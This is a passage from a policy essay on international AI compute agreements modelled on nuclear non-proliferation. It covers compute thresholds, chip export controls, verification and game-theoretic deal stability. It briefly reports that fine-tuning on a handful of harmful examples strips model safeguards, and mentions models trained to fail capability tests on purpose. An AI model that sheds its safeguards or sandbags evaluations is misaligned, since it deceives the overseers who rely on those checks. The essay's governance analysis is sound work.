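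Separating military from civilian uses would also miss some of the dangers that the proposals address. A compute agreement that forbade all military use would restrict harmless activities, such as an army's use of AI to plan fuel deliveries. It would still permit the civilian projects that worry MIRI most, in which a company might train a model that escapes human control. The nuclear treaty itself forbids explosive devices rather than all military uses.

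### What a model can do

The most direct rule would be based on a model's abilities. A developer could train and run any model that did not give serious help with acts such as building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. The hospital's scan reader would easily pass such a test, but the model the hospital used at night might not.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's capabilities. The main difficulty is that nobody can confidently predict them before training. Belfield adds that developers often discover an ability only after training, or even after release, when someone may already have stolen the model. Regulators can know the amount of training compute in advance, so they use it as a substitute for capabilities.

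Measurement is improving, but it has not revealed a natural boundary. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here α determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The trend was close to a straight line, so a legal limit at any point on it would be a convention, like the 20 per cent threshold for highly enriched uranium.

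A single measure of overall capability also misses differences that matter for safety. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, and that several did worse than predicted on a test involving images. A model of modest general ability could likewise be unusually good at designing pathogens. An agreement would need separate tests for each danger, and the parties would have to agree on those tests and stop developers from training models to fail them on purpose.

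Fine-tuning, a small amount of further training on selected examples, can make an earlier test misleading. Gomes describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The method worked on both open-weight models and models that users could reach only through a company's service. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards in minutes. This fine-tuning uses far less compute than any threshold in the table.

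This kind of fine-tuning mostly releases an ability that the model already had, so inspectors can test a model better by first trying to remove its safeguards. Longer training can add new abilities, which is why the MIRI agreement also limits further training of old models to 10²³ FLOP. But 16 H100s at 40 per cent use could reach that limit in six months without exceeding the cluster limit. Training beyond the first 18 days would break the reporting rule, but inspectors would have no declared facility to visit.

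Open-weight models are a harder problem because once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without training it. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel. Published weights let a user skip the most expensive part of making an AI model, while someone who knows how to design a bomb still needs the uranium. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement could not stop people from using models already published, though it could prevent large modifications.

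By 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and free programs could run compressed versions on consumer computers. Limits on training or cluster size do not help once a model is in circulation, so an agreement would have to stop developers from publishing it, including developers in countries allowed to build it. In Article I of the NPT, the nuclear-weapon states make a similar promise not to transfer their weapons.

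### How quickly the thresholds go out of date

As algorithms and data improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. A compute threshold meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach therefore has to fall over time. Estimates of how fast the compute needed declines differ widely.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, found that it halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, and a study of open models found about threefold.

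Recent estimates tend to be higher. Ho and colleagues' figures were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated progress of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It included improvements made after initial training, which the older studies mostly left out.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the required compute falls by a factor of several each year, perhaps ten or more. It also warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by almost a factor of ten, and that much of the gain may come from better data.

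The table applies different rates to an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column gives the time until a year of training on 16 H100s, again at 40 per cent use, could produce the same ability.

| Improvement per year | Compute needed after three years | When 16 H100s could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | After 5.6 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | After 3.5 years |
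| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP | After 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | After 1.5 years |

At the slowest of these rates, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would still keep the ability out of reach after three years. At the sixfold rate it would not, though training on 16 chips would take more than two years. At the two fastest rates, training on 16 chips would take six weeks or less.

The highest figures call for some caution. MIRI's estimate measures catch-up, meaning how little compute developers need to reach a level that others have already reached. Followers can copy published methods and train on the outputs of the leaders' models, and newer models may be better prepared for the tests. The worldwide halt that MIRI proposes would remove some of the help followers get from leaders. The higher estimates are more relevant to an arrangement such as NPT+, in which a few great powers would continue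 to advance and the restrained parties would be the followers.

There is also evidence that small projects benefit less from new algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade (about 2.3-fold a year), compared with 22,000-fold (about 2.7-fold a year) in an earlier study. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain might have been only 20-fold over the whole period. If gains depend on scale, averages from large runs overstate how quickly abilities reach small clusters. But 10¹⁶ FLOP is a millionth of the lowest threshold in the MIRI agreement, so the finding is only limited reassurance about runs of 10²² FLOP and above.

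### Whether AI is too general and too gradual for a line

Some critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes two objections that bear on where to draw a line.

AI has a wider range of uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important political use of fission is the bomb. AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every sector, and many of its military uses, such as helping staff make decisions, are not weapons. Controls strict enough to prevent the dangerous uses of AI would therefore interfere with many others.

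The other objection is that AI's strategic value is a matter of degree. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner, whereas the value of AI, like that of electricity or aircraft carriers, depends on quality and quantity. The commentary accepts that superintelligence might be an exception but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found such objections common. She responds that the comparison can supply concepts and warnings even where the technologies differ, and that discovering a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a useful result. This is a good reason to study the treaty, but it does not show how to separate peaceful uses of compute from dangerous ones.

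A more practical reply is that a line only has to separate frontier training runs from all other uses of AI. Belfield notes that only a few companies can carry out such runs, once or twice a year. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, released in 2019. Another increase of that size by 2030 would require tens of millions of H100-equivalents, about five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. A run that large would be easy to distinguish from a hospital's use of AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a threshold as an "initial filter" for finding models that may pose a high risk.

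The reply answers much of the first objection, because most users of AI would never come near the threshold and regulators could leave them alone. But a threshold does not separate a frontier model's peaceful uses from its dangerous ones. The same model might design drugs, write software and help plan cyberattacks. A state that agreed not to train it would give up all of these uses, whereas a state that renounces nuclear weapons gives up no electricity. The state could still buy or rent some of the model's benefits, but it would then depend on a supplier for things that a buyer of nuclear technology could produce at home.

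Because compute lies on a continuous scale, a limit on it would be easier to write than to keep stable. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests shows that governments can agree on a number along such a scale. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued, the leaders' runs would be 125 times larger after three years, and a state that had stopped at today's frontier would be giving up more each year. If most of the value of nuclear weapons comes from the first one, as AI Frontiers argues, a non-nuclear-weapon state gives up most of that value at once.

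### How long a line could last

A workable agreement would probably combine several of these rules. Inspectors can monitor facilities with clusters above a set size, and training runs above a set size can require permission. Capability tests can then correct both thresholds by exempting harmless models and catching small ones that turn out to be dangerous. Distinguishing training from inference helps with large new projects, but it helps less as developers shift more compute to inference. A ban on military users adds only a promise, and exporters can use chip type only to decide what to track.

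How long a compute threshold remains useful depends on the purpose of the exchange. Belfield expects thresholds for regulation to rise over time, so that they still cover only a few frontier systems. A deal that offers chips in return for accepting regulation could use a rising threshold as long as the best models need much more compute than the rest. As the threshold rose, older kinds of system would no longer be scrutinized, which is acceptable only if those systems prove safe or societies have prepared for them.

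A deal that offers chips for not building dangerous systems needs a compute threshold that falls over time. On the estimates above, in about one and a half to six years, 16 H100s would be enough to produce an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The MIRI agreement tries to slow this by restricting research, but *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open how much such bans would help. Once 16 H100s are enough, the agreement would have to track individual machines or accept that the ability had spread.

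The parties would also need a way to change the thresholds, which the treaty's ban on explosive devices has never required. Under the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately for thirty days. A longer change would need approval from the executive council, which initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. The If Anyone Builds It draft would let a fifteen-member council decide by majority. Under either proposal, most restrained parties would have little say over a limit that would probably keep tightening. A country that bought chips might gradually lose the right to use them in ways that were legal when they arrived, whereas one that bought a reactor in 1970 could run it for decades under the same promise.

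## Whether chips can be withheld, checked and withdrawn

A compute threshold constrains a buyer only if the buyer risks losing chips by crossing it. Suppliers must therefore be able to refuse a sale, find out how a buyer uses the chips it has, and stop supplying a buyer that breaks its promise. Chip suppliers can refuse sales more easily than uranium suppliers can, but they have more difficulty seeing what buyers are doing. A cut-off would also hurt some chip buyers far more than others.

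### How few firms make the chips

Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the chip supply chain, compared with the 6 to 59 that make each controlled nuclear item. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation in 2023. Several near-monopolies in the supply chain still earn high margins even though rivals have tried to enter, which Belfield takes as a sign that entry is hard. The United States and four allies could therefore refuse advanced chips to almost any country, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group has to get more than forty governments to cooperate.

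Chip controls can also survive more leakage than nuclear controls. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 may be enough for a bomb, so one small lost shipment matters. A frontier training run takes tens of thousands of chips, so a few hundred smuggled ones would not be enough. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect small amounts of unregistered compute to escape any system without undermining control of the most powerful models. But this margin shrinks as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs.

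### American controls on China

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. A year later it extended the restrictions to chips shipped to third countries for companies headquartered in China, but left unclear whether those companies could rent chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres in Southeast Asia began renting chips to Chinese firms. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

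Direct sales resumed on paper in January 2026, when BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and began judging each application. The H200 was then about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reports that by May Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 each. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

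In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, but some 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them into the mainland (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

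On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. The chips had brought in $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia gave no reason for stopping. The US government still bans sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

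Two days later a new American rule on rented chips took effect. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting around the export controls through data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, half the estimate for GPT-4. A Chinese firm can still rent enough chips for ordinary business, but not enough to train a frontier model.

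In less than a year, Washington had loosened one control and tightened another. BIS described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. According to the rule, renting chips to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023, though many of the companies involved had understood otherwise. None of the reported reasons for these changes concerned how China regulates AI. The controls show that the United States can refuse to sell chips, but they have given Beijing little reason to believe that restraint would earn it access.

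### China's reluctance to buy

An exchange also needs a buyer who wants what is on offer, and Beijing has been restricting purchases of chips that Washington was willing to sell. It wanted Chinese companies to use domestic chips, and it reportedly feared that the H200s contained hidden vulnerabilities, because they had to pass through American territory so that the US government could collect its 25 per cent share of the sales. Officials told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research.

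Chinese companies were keener. After Washington restricted rentals, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). Even when Beijing admitted the first H200s in August, most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The restrictions left the companies with less computing power, and Beijing evidently considered a domestic chip industry worth the loss.

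Beijing was turning down older chips from a supplier that might change its mind within months. A lasting right to buy the newest chips would be a better offer, but nobody has tested whether Beijing would accept it.

China can withhold exports too. It suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Its commerce ministry has also threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. A country that supplies chips but depends on its customer for minerals may hesitate to cut that customer off, even over a clear violation.

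### Smuggling and Chinese-made chips

Estimates of chip smuggling are vague. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that most assessments found the diversion of chips "relatively small". Nine months later AI Frontiers cited reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Neither source gives a number. A more recent study, described in The Indian Express, found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models which suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips. This is evidence of access to banned chips, but it does not show how many chips the developers used, or whether they smuggled them or rented them abroad.

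Assessments of Chinese chipmaking also differ. Ansari cites one analyst who considers it generations behind in areas such as extreme ultraviolet lithography, and another who sees the newest Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. Both could be right, since a country may design a good chip without the machines to make it cheaply in large numbers. James reported that by August 2026 domestic chips dominated the Chinese market. But Washington and Beijing had both kept foreign competitors out, so market share is weak evidence of quality.

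Refusing to sell chips may weaken a supplier's ability to withhold them later. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's own innovation, while lax ones let the rival keep evading them.

### Whether AI has an excludable input

AI Frontiers argues that AI depends on no excludable good, meaning one whose owners can keep others from getting it. An export cartel works only when its members control something nobody can get elsewhere, such as plutonium and enriched uranium in the nuclear regime. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute, but a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States hold only a temporary lead, and better algorithms can partly replace chips. If free models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armed forces, states will also have less reason to buy restricted chips in bulk.

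A 2026 essay that the Azerbaijani outlet Minval published in Russian argues that inspectors can track nuclear material far more easily than the components of AI. It adds that governments built nuclear weapons themselves, whereas private companies with strong commercial motives build most AI.

Supporters of compute controls reply that suppliers can withhold chips, unlike the other ingredients of AI. Sastry and colleagues contrast chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can copy and share. Belfield adds that stockpiling chips is of little use because they go out of date so quickly, so a supplier can put pressure even on a company that already owns many.

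Nuclear suppliers could delay a determined state but not exclude it for good, so the nuclear case is weaker than the objection implies. A state with uranium and the right plant can make its own plutonium and enriched uranium, and India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all obtained bomb material despite other countries' efforts to prevent it. Chip suppliers can probably also delay a determined state, but for a shorter time. Belfield judged in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was years or even decades away. If the lower end of that range is right, withholding chips might support an agreement for a few years, but not one meant to last as long as the NPT.

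### What an inspector can count

The core of nuclear safeguards is bookkeeping. For each facility and period, the IAEA compares what should be there with what its inspectors find:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero because nobody can measure powders, liquids and residues exactly. If a plant handled 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 a year and measured it to within 1 per cent, an apparent loss of 50 kilograms, two significant quantities, could be entirely measurement error. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, environmental samples and satellite images.

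Chips are easier to count than uranium, and a registry of 100,000 chips should account for every one. But a uranium sample shows how enriched it is, while a chip looks the same whatever it has computed. A registry therefore measures a buyer's computing capacity, and inspectors need other evidence of how the buyer uses it.

Electricity use provides some evidence of large-scale AI training. Training BLOOM, an openly published language model, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw hundreds of times as much. An inspector could hardly miss a site that size. But power use alone does not distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring it would raise a false alarm.

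Software can recognize training from a combination of signals, such as power, network traffic and memory use. In one test it was 95 per cent accurate across ten kinds of model. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs it flags could be false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 jobs are large training runs and that the software is right 95 per cent of the time about every kind of job. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 500 other jobs. The test took place in cooperative data centres, and researchers have not systematically checked how well the method works when an operator wants to hide its training runs.

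Belfield's plan would check a chip's location by timing its reply to a server. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. According to an estimate in Ansari's survey, a worldwide system would use a few dozen servers and cost under $1 million over several years.

Checking the size of a training run is harder. Under one proposal, a developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals and record the data used between them. An inspector could then repeat a few parts of the training and check whether the results matched the saved copies. Nobody has yet shown how to do this both securely and efficiently.

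### Which checks are ready

Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing compute rules. The main ones fall into four groups:

| Readiness in April 2026 | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records; power monitoring; recognizing training in cooperative data centres; physical inspection; export controls |
| Near term | Chip registries; location checks by software; identity checks on cloud customers |
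| Needs research and development | Counters on chips that record FLOP; proof of what a training run involved; remote switch-off |
| Speculative | Training runs that can start only with several parties' cryptographic approval |

The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most are among the least developed. Counters on chips, for example, would take leading firms an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If the firms had started in April 2026, the counters would come into general use between late 2031 and early 2034. By then, at all but the slowest rates of algorithmic progress considered earlier, 16 H100s could achieve abilities that take 10²⁶ FLOP to produce today. Existing laws rely on developers' own figures for training compute.

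The ratings may understate what companies have built privately, because they come from a review of published work and Ansari chose the more cautious judgment where sources disagreed. Even on these ratings, a simple agreement would be possible, since inspectors could start visiting large declared data centres without new technology, much as the MIRI agreement proposes. Nuclear inspection also developed gradually. Belfield notes that the IAEA was thirteen years old before governments settled on a model inspection agreement.

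### Whether the parties would accept the checks

Inspection can fail for political or commercial reasons as well as technical ones. The Soviet Union's refusal to admit inspectors blocked several arms control agreements during the Cold War, and the agreements reached in the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared exposing trade secrets. Data centres hold both commercial and military secrets. Belfield suggests limiting visits to the largest clusters and letting inspectors examine a few randomly chosen chips for tampering, without seeing what the cluster computes.

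The country that designs a chip might design its built-in checks to its own advantage. Beijing's suspicion of the H200 shows how seriously a buyer may take this risk. Aarne and Petrie propose that rivals design the security features together and justify every choice to one another. If they could not cooperate that closely, each side could build its own monitoring processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave conflicting results. They consider this feasible, although both sides would still have to trust the casing around the processors. Ansari argues that the protection need not be perfect as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can later find, which is also how nuclear safeguards work.

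### Stopping supply

A power reactor stops when its fuel runs out, which gave the United States its leverage over Taiwan in the 1970s. A chip needs only electricity, so a buyer can keep using it after the supplier cuts off sales. The United States now claims some authority over chips already exported. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre needs permission to start using its existing chips to serve a restricted customer, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Centres that already serve such customers have ninety days to get a licence or face future export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those restrictions would deter only owners who want more American chips.

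Remote switch-off would make chips more like reactors, although the IAEA has no comparable power over reactors. In one design, a chip would need its digital licence renewed regularly and would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance if the licence expired. Ansari considers the idea politically speculative because a government would be reluctant to run essential services on chips that another country could disable.

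If the chips have no off switch, ending sales works by making the buyer fall behind. Suppose a buyer and the leading developer each have 100,000 H100-equivalents when sales stop. A tenth of the buyer's chips fail or are retired each year, and it cannot replace them. The leader's capacity doubles every six months, as the compute used to train frontier models has done. Algorithms improve threefold a year, and the buyer can still use the improvements.

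| Years after cut-off | Buyer's chips (H100-equivalents) | Leader's chips (H100-equivalents) | Buyer's capacity relative to leader's | Same, if the leader doubles only once a year | Buyer's chips, adjusted for better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 400,000 | 23% | 45% | 270,000 |
| 2 | 81,000 | 1.6 million | 5% | 20% | 729,000 |
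| 3 | 72,900 | 6.4 million | 1% | 9% | 2 million |

The buyer falls far behind the leader within two years, roughly the time a reactor takes to run out of fuel. Domestic production would slow this. But even if the buyer could make enough chips to double its capacity every year, it would have an eighth of the leader's capacity after three years.

The last column shows why a cut-off might not make anyone safer. After three years the buyer has fewer chips, but it can do about twenty times as much with them because algorithms have improved. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken it 29 days at the start, and it could now match the resulting model in a day and a half. The leader benefits from the same algorithms, so the buyer's relative position is no better, but the buyer could much more easily build a model that was dangerous at the start.

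The threat of a cut-off is therefore strongest against a company or state that wants to compete at the frontier. A party that had agreed not to build frontier systems would have less to lose. Its hospitals and factories could keep running existing models on existing chips, and would miss mainly the growth and lower costs that newer chips would have brought. The threat would work better if chips were exchanged for regulation, as in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, than if they were exchanged for not building frontier systems, because a state that only regulated its developers could still compete at the frontier.

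A supplier cannot undo a training run or recall the weights it produced. With 100,000 H100s, a buyer could break its promise and finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a month, before inspectors reported it and governments agreed on a response. With 10,000, the same run would take about 290 days. A supplier worried about a sudden breach would do better to limit how many chips the buyer holds at any time than to rely on cutting the buyer off afterwards, although a limit would also reduce what the buyer gains from the exchange.

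## When a leader would trade access for a rival's restraint

The threat of a cut-off deters a buyer from cheating only if the buyer gains more from the deal than from breaking it. The supplier has to prefer the deal too. No court can order a great power to deliver chips or abandon a training run. Both sides may want the exchange today, but neither can guarantee that its government will still want it later, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

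### A deal without a court

A simple repeated game shows why both sides might keep such a deal. The leader has the most advanced AI and sells chips to a follower, which agrees not to build frontier systems. Each year both decide whether to keep the deal. If either breaks it, the chip sales stop and the two race from then on. Each side values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff this year, so 1 unit every year, starting now, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

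Suppose a side gets c a year under the deal, b in the year it breaks the deal, and r a year in the race that follows. With a discount factor δ, here 0.9, it keeps the deal if

c / (1 − δ) ≥ b + δ × r / (1 − δ)

The payoffs below are invented for illustration.

| Player | Yearly, under the deal | Once, on breaking it | Yearly, in a race | Value of keeping the deal | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
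| Follower that depends on supplied chips | 10 | 16 | 4 | 100 | 52 |
| Follower with good home-made chips | 10 | 16 | 10 | 100 | 106 |
| Leader with a serious rival | 8 | 12 | 3 | 80 | 39 |
| Leader with a weak rival | 8 | 12 | 7.9 | 80 | 83.1 |

The follower gets 16 by training a frontier system while chips are still arriving, and the leader gets 12 by keeping its chips while the follower is still holding back. A dependent follower and a worried leader both do clearly better by keeping the deal. The follower leaves once a race would give it more than about 9.3 a year, which growing Chinese chip output might eventually make possible, and the leader leaves once a race would give it more than about 7.6. Meeting one limit makes the other harder to meet, because a stronger follower needs the leader's chips less and a weaker one gives the leader less reason to send them.

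More patience would fix only one of the two failures. A leader with a weak rival would keep the deal if the leader's discount factor were 0.98. The follower with good domestic chips would cheat however patient it was, because racing is worth as much to it each year as the deal, and cheating adds a bonus at the start.

Governments that expect the contest to end soon behave like impatient ones. If there were a 50% chance each year that someone would reach a decisive form of AI and end the game, the effective discount factor would fall to 0.45. The dependent follower would then get 18.2 from complying and 19.3 from cheating, so even that follower would cheat.

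The game also assumes that the leader notices cheating within a year. If the dependent follower could collect its cheating payoff of 16 for longer, it would still comply if it expected to be caught within six years, but not if detection took seven. A follower whose race payoff was 9 would comply only if it expected to be caught in the first year. Slow inspection might therefore be enough to deter a weak follower but not a strong one.

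The design of an agreement can change these payoffs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) looks for the agreement that would least improve the first defector's chance of winning the race, which amounts to lowering b. It adds that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the risk of catastrophe, because breaking it brings that risk back for both sides.

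A harder problem is that the leader might not stop supplying a follower that cheats. Suppose a race is worth 3 a year to the leader, but tolerating the follower's cheating is worth 5 because chip sales continue and no dangerous race begins. The leader would then tolerate the cheating, as the United States did when it waived sanctions on India and Pakistan. A follower that expected this would cheat every year, which is worth 160 to it.

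Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds a similar problem in a model of a joint pause in frontier development. In the most dangerous version of the model, a race from the start carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating early in the pause would rather stay paused than restart development, so its threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less likely to end in catastrophe.

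The two sides may fail to reach a deal even when both would gain from keeping it. If each expects the other to race, each does best by racing too. Gan's model also has this second outcome, in which both sides race.

### Neither too close nor too far behind

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) gives a fuller model of the trade. The paper is a draft marked as preliminary and not for citation without permission, and no journal version appears to exist. The Centre for the Governance of AI has published the abstract, which gives the main results. The model's details deserve less confidence than those of a refereed article, but the simple game above does not depend on them.

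In the model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI, one starting ahead of the other. Each period runs as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. Research may produce a discovery. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states.
3. If a discovery crosses an unknown threshold, the state that made it reaches "transformative AI" and the race ends. The winner receives a benefit in every later period and the loser bears a cost.
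4. Otherwise, the state that is ahead chooses how much of its extra knowledge to share.

Under the deal, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes, or the follower does research, the deal ends for good. The leader is certain to win, and the follower gains knowledge without doing the research itself. Both suffer fewer failures, since only one of them is experimenting.

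A deal can be easiest when the follower is far behind, which Stafford and Trager call the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. This happens when ordinary AI advances are worth little, since a distant follower then gives up research even if the leader shares nothing. If failures are costly enough, the leader may also share with a follower that has almost no chance of winning, to stop it from experimenting.

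When ordinary advances are worth more, even a follower with no chance of winning keeps researching to benefit its hospitals, factories and armed forces. The leader will then share only if the follower is close enough to threaten its victory, and the follower will accept only if it is not too close to the leader. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks" effect.

In the example, a state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery each period, and one new discovery in ten brings transformative AI. A leader working alone would therefore need 25 periods on average to reach it. Winning has a payoff of 1 a period and losing has a payoff of −4. These inputs also determine the follower's chance of winning a race, which is one half when the two states are level and falls by about 31 per cent with each discovery the follower is behind.

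| Gap, in discoveries | Follower's chance of winning a race | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Breaks the deal | Keeps it |
| 2 | 24% | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 3 | 17% | Keeps it | Breaks it |

In this example, the leader keeps sharing only when the gap is two discoveries. A drop of seven percentage points in the follower's chances makes the leader stop, which suggests that the range of gaps that sustain sharing can be narrow. Other inputs give a wider range, and some give none. A "discovery" has no fixed equivalent in months or chips, so we can't tell from the example whether China is now at the right distance from the United States.

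Higher stakes can make a deal easier. If the penalty for losing is 1 a period instead of 4, no gap between leader and follower produces a deal in this example. The follower would concede the race at any distance, but the leader has too little to fear from losing and never shares. For the Goldilocks effect to appear, discoveries must also come quickly, and each must have only a small chance of ending the race. Cooperation in the simple game also failed when the end seemed near.

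Stafford and Trager see the same pattern in the nuclear treaty. They argue that the superpowers offered civilian technology because several states were close to having a bomb, and that most other governments accepted because they were not too close to having one. They cite the historian Dane Swango, who rejects the idea that the treaty was a technology bargain but records that non-aligned states and the superpowers' own allies refused to accept unequal rules without something in return.

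The episode fits the model, but other explanations fit it too. Many of the states closest to a bomb also had American protection. The leaders had built their own bombs years earlier, so they were trying to keep others from following rather than to get there first.

The right distance between leader and follower may not last, either. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a developer of transformative AI could pull further ahead, because its systems would speed up its research. They also expect a state's support for limits to weaken as it grows more confident of winning. A leader could therefore lose interest in an exchange even if its follower had kept every promise.

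### Why payments may fail where shared knowledge works

The leader could instead pay the follower not to race. If it paid everything at once, the follower could take the money and race anyway. Regular payments avoid that problem, but the leader keeps advancing while the follower stands still. The follower's threat to race therefore fades, and eventually the leader can stop paying without much risk.

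In the simple game, suppose the follower expects the leader to stop providing access next year. Complying this year is worth 46 to the follower, 10 now and 36 from the race afterwards, while cheating now is worth 52. The follower therefore cheats this year. The leader expects that and stops a year earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so neither side signs.

Shared knowledge can prevent this by keeping the gap constant. The follower remains able to race, so the leader still has a reason to share. This result is uncomfortable because the deal lasts only if the leader keeps its rival capable of hurting it. Payments work better for some other parameter values in the model, especially when discoveries are rare and the lead grows slowly.

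This is a problem for NPT+, because economic compensation and remote use of advanced AI would do little to preserve an excluded state's ability to build its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that great powers are tempted to stop providing inducements. If they did stop, a restrained party that had dismantled its frontier projects would have little to threaten them with.

Sharing can also work when checks are imperfect. In one extension, the follower can do research secretly. It often has little to gain from this if transformative AI is far off or if failures are likely, since a failure would expose the secret research. In another, the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one piece of knowledge on a fixed schedule. This can work too, but the gap between them may close completely by chance. The leader would then have nothing to hand over, and the follower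 could not tell whether the cause was bad luck or cheating.

### When the good is chips

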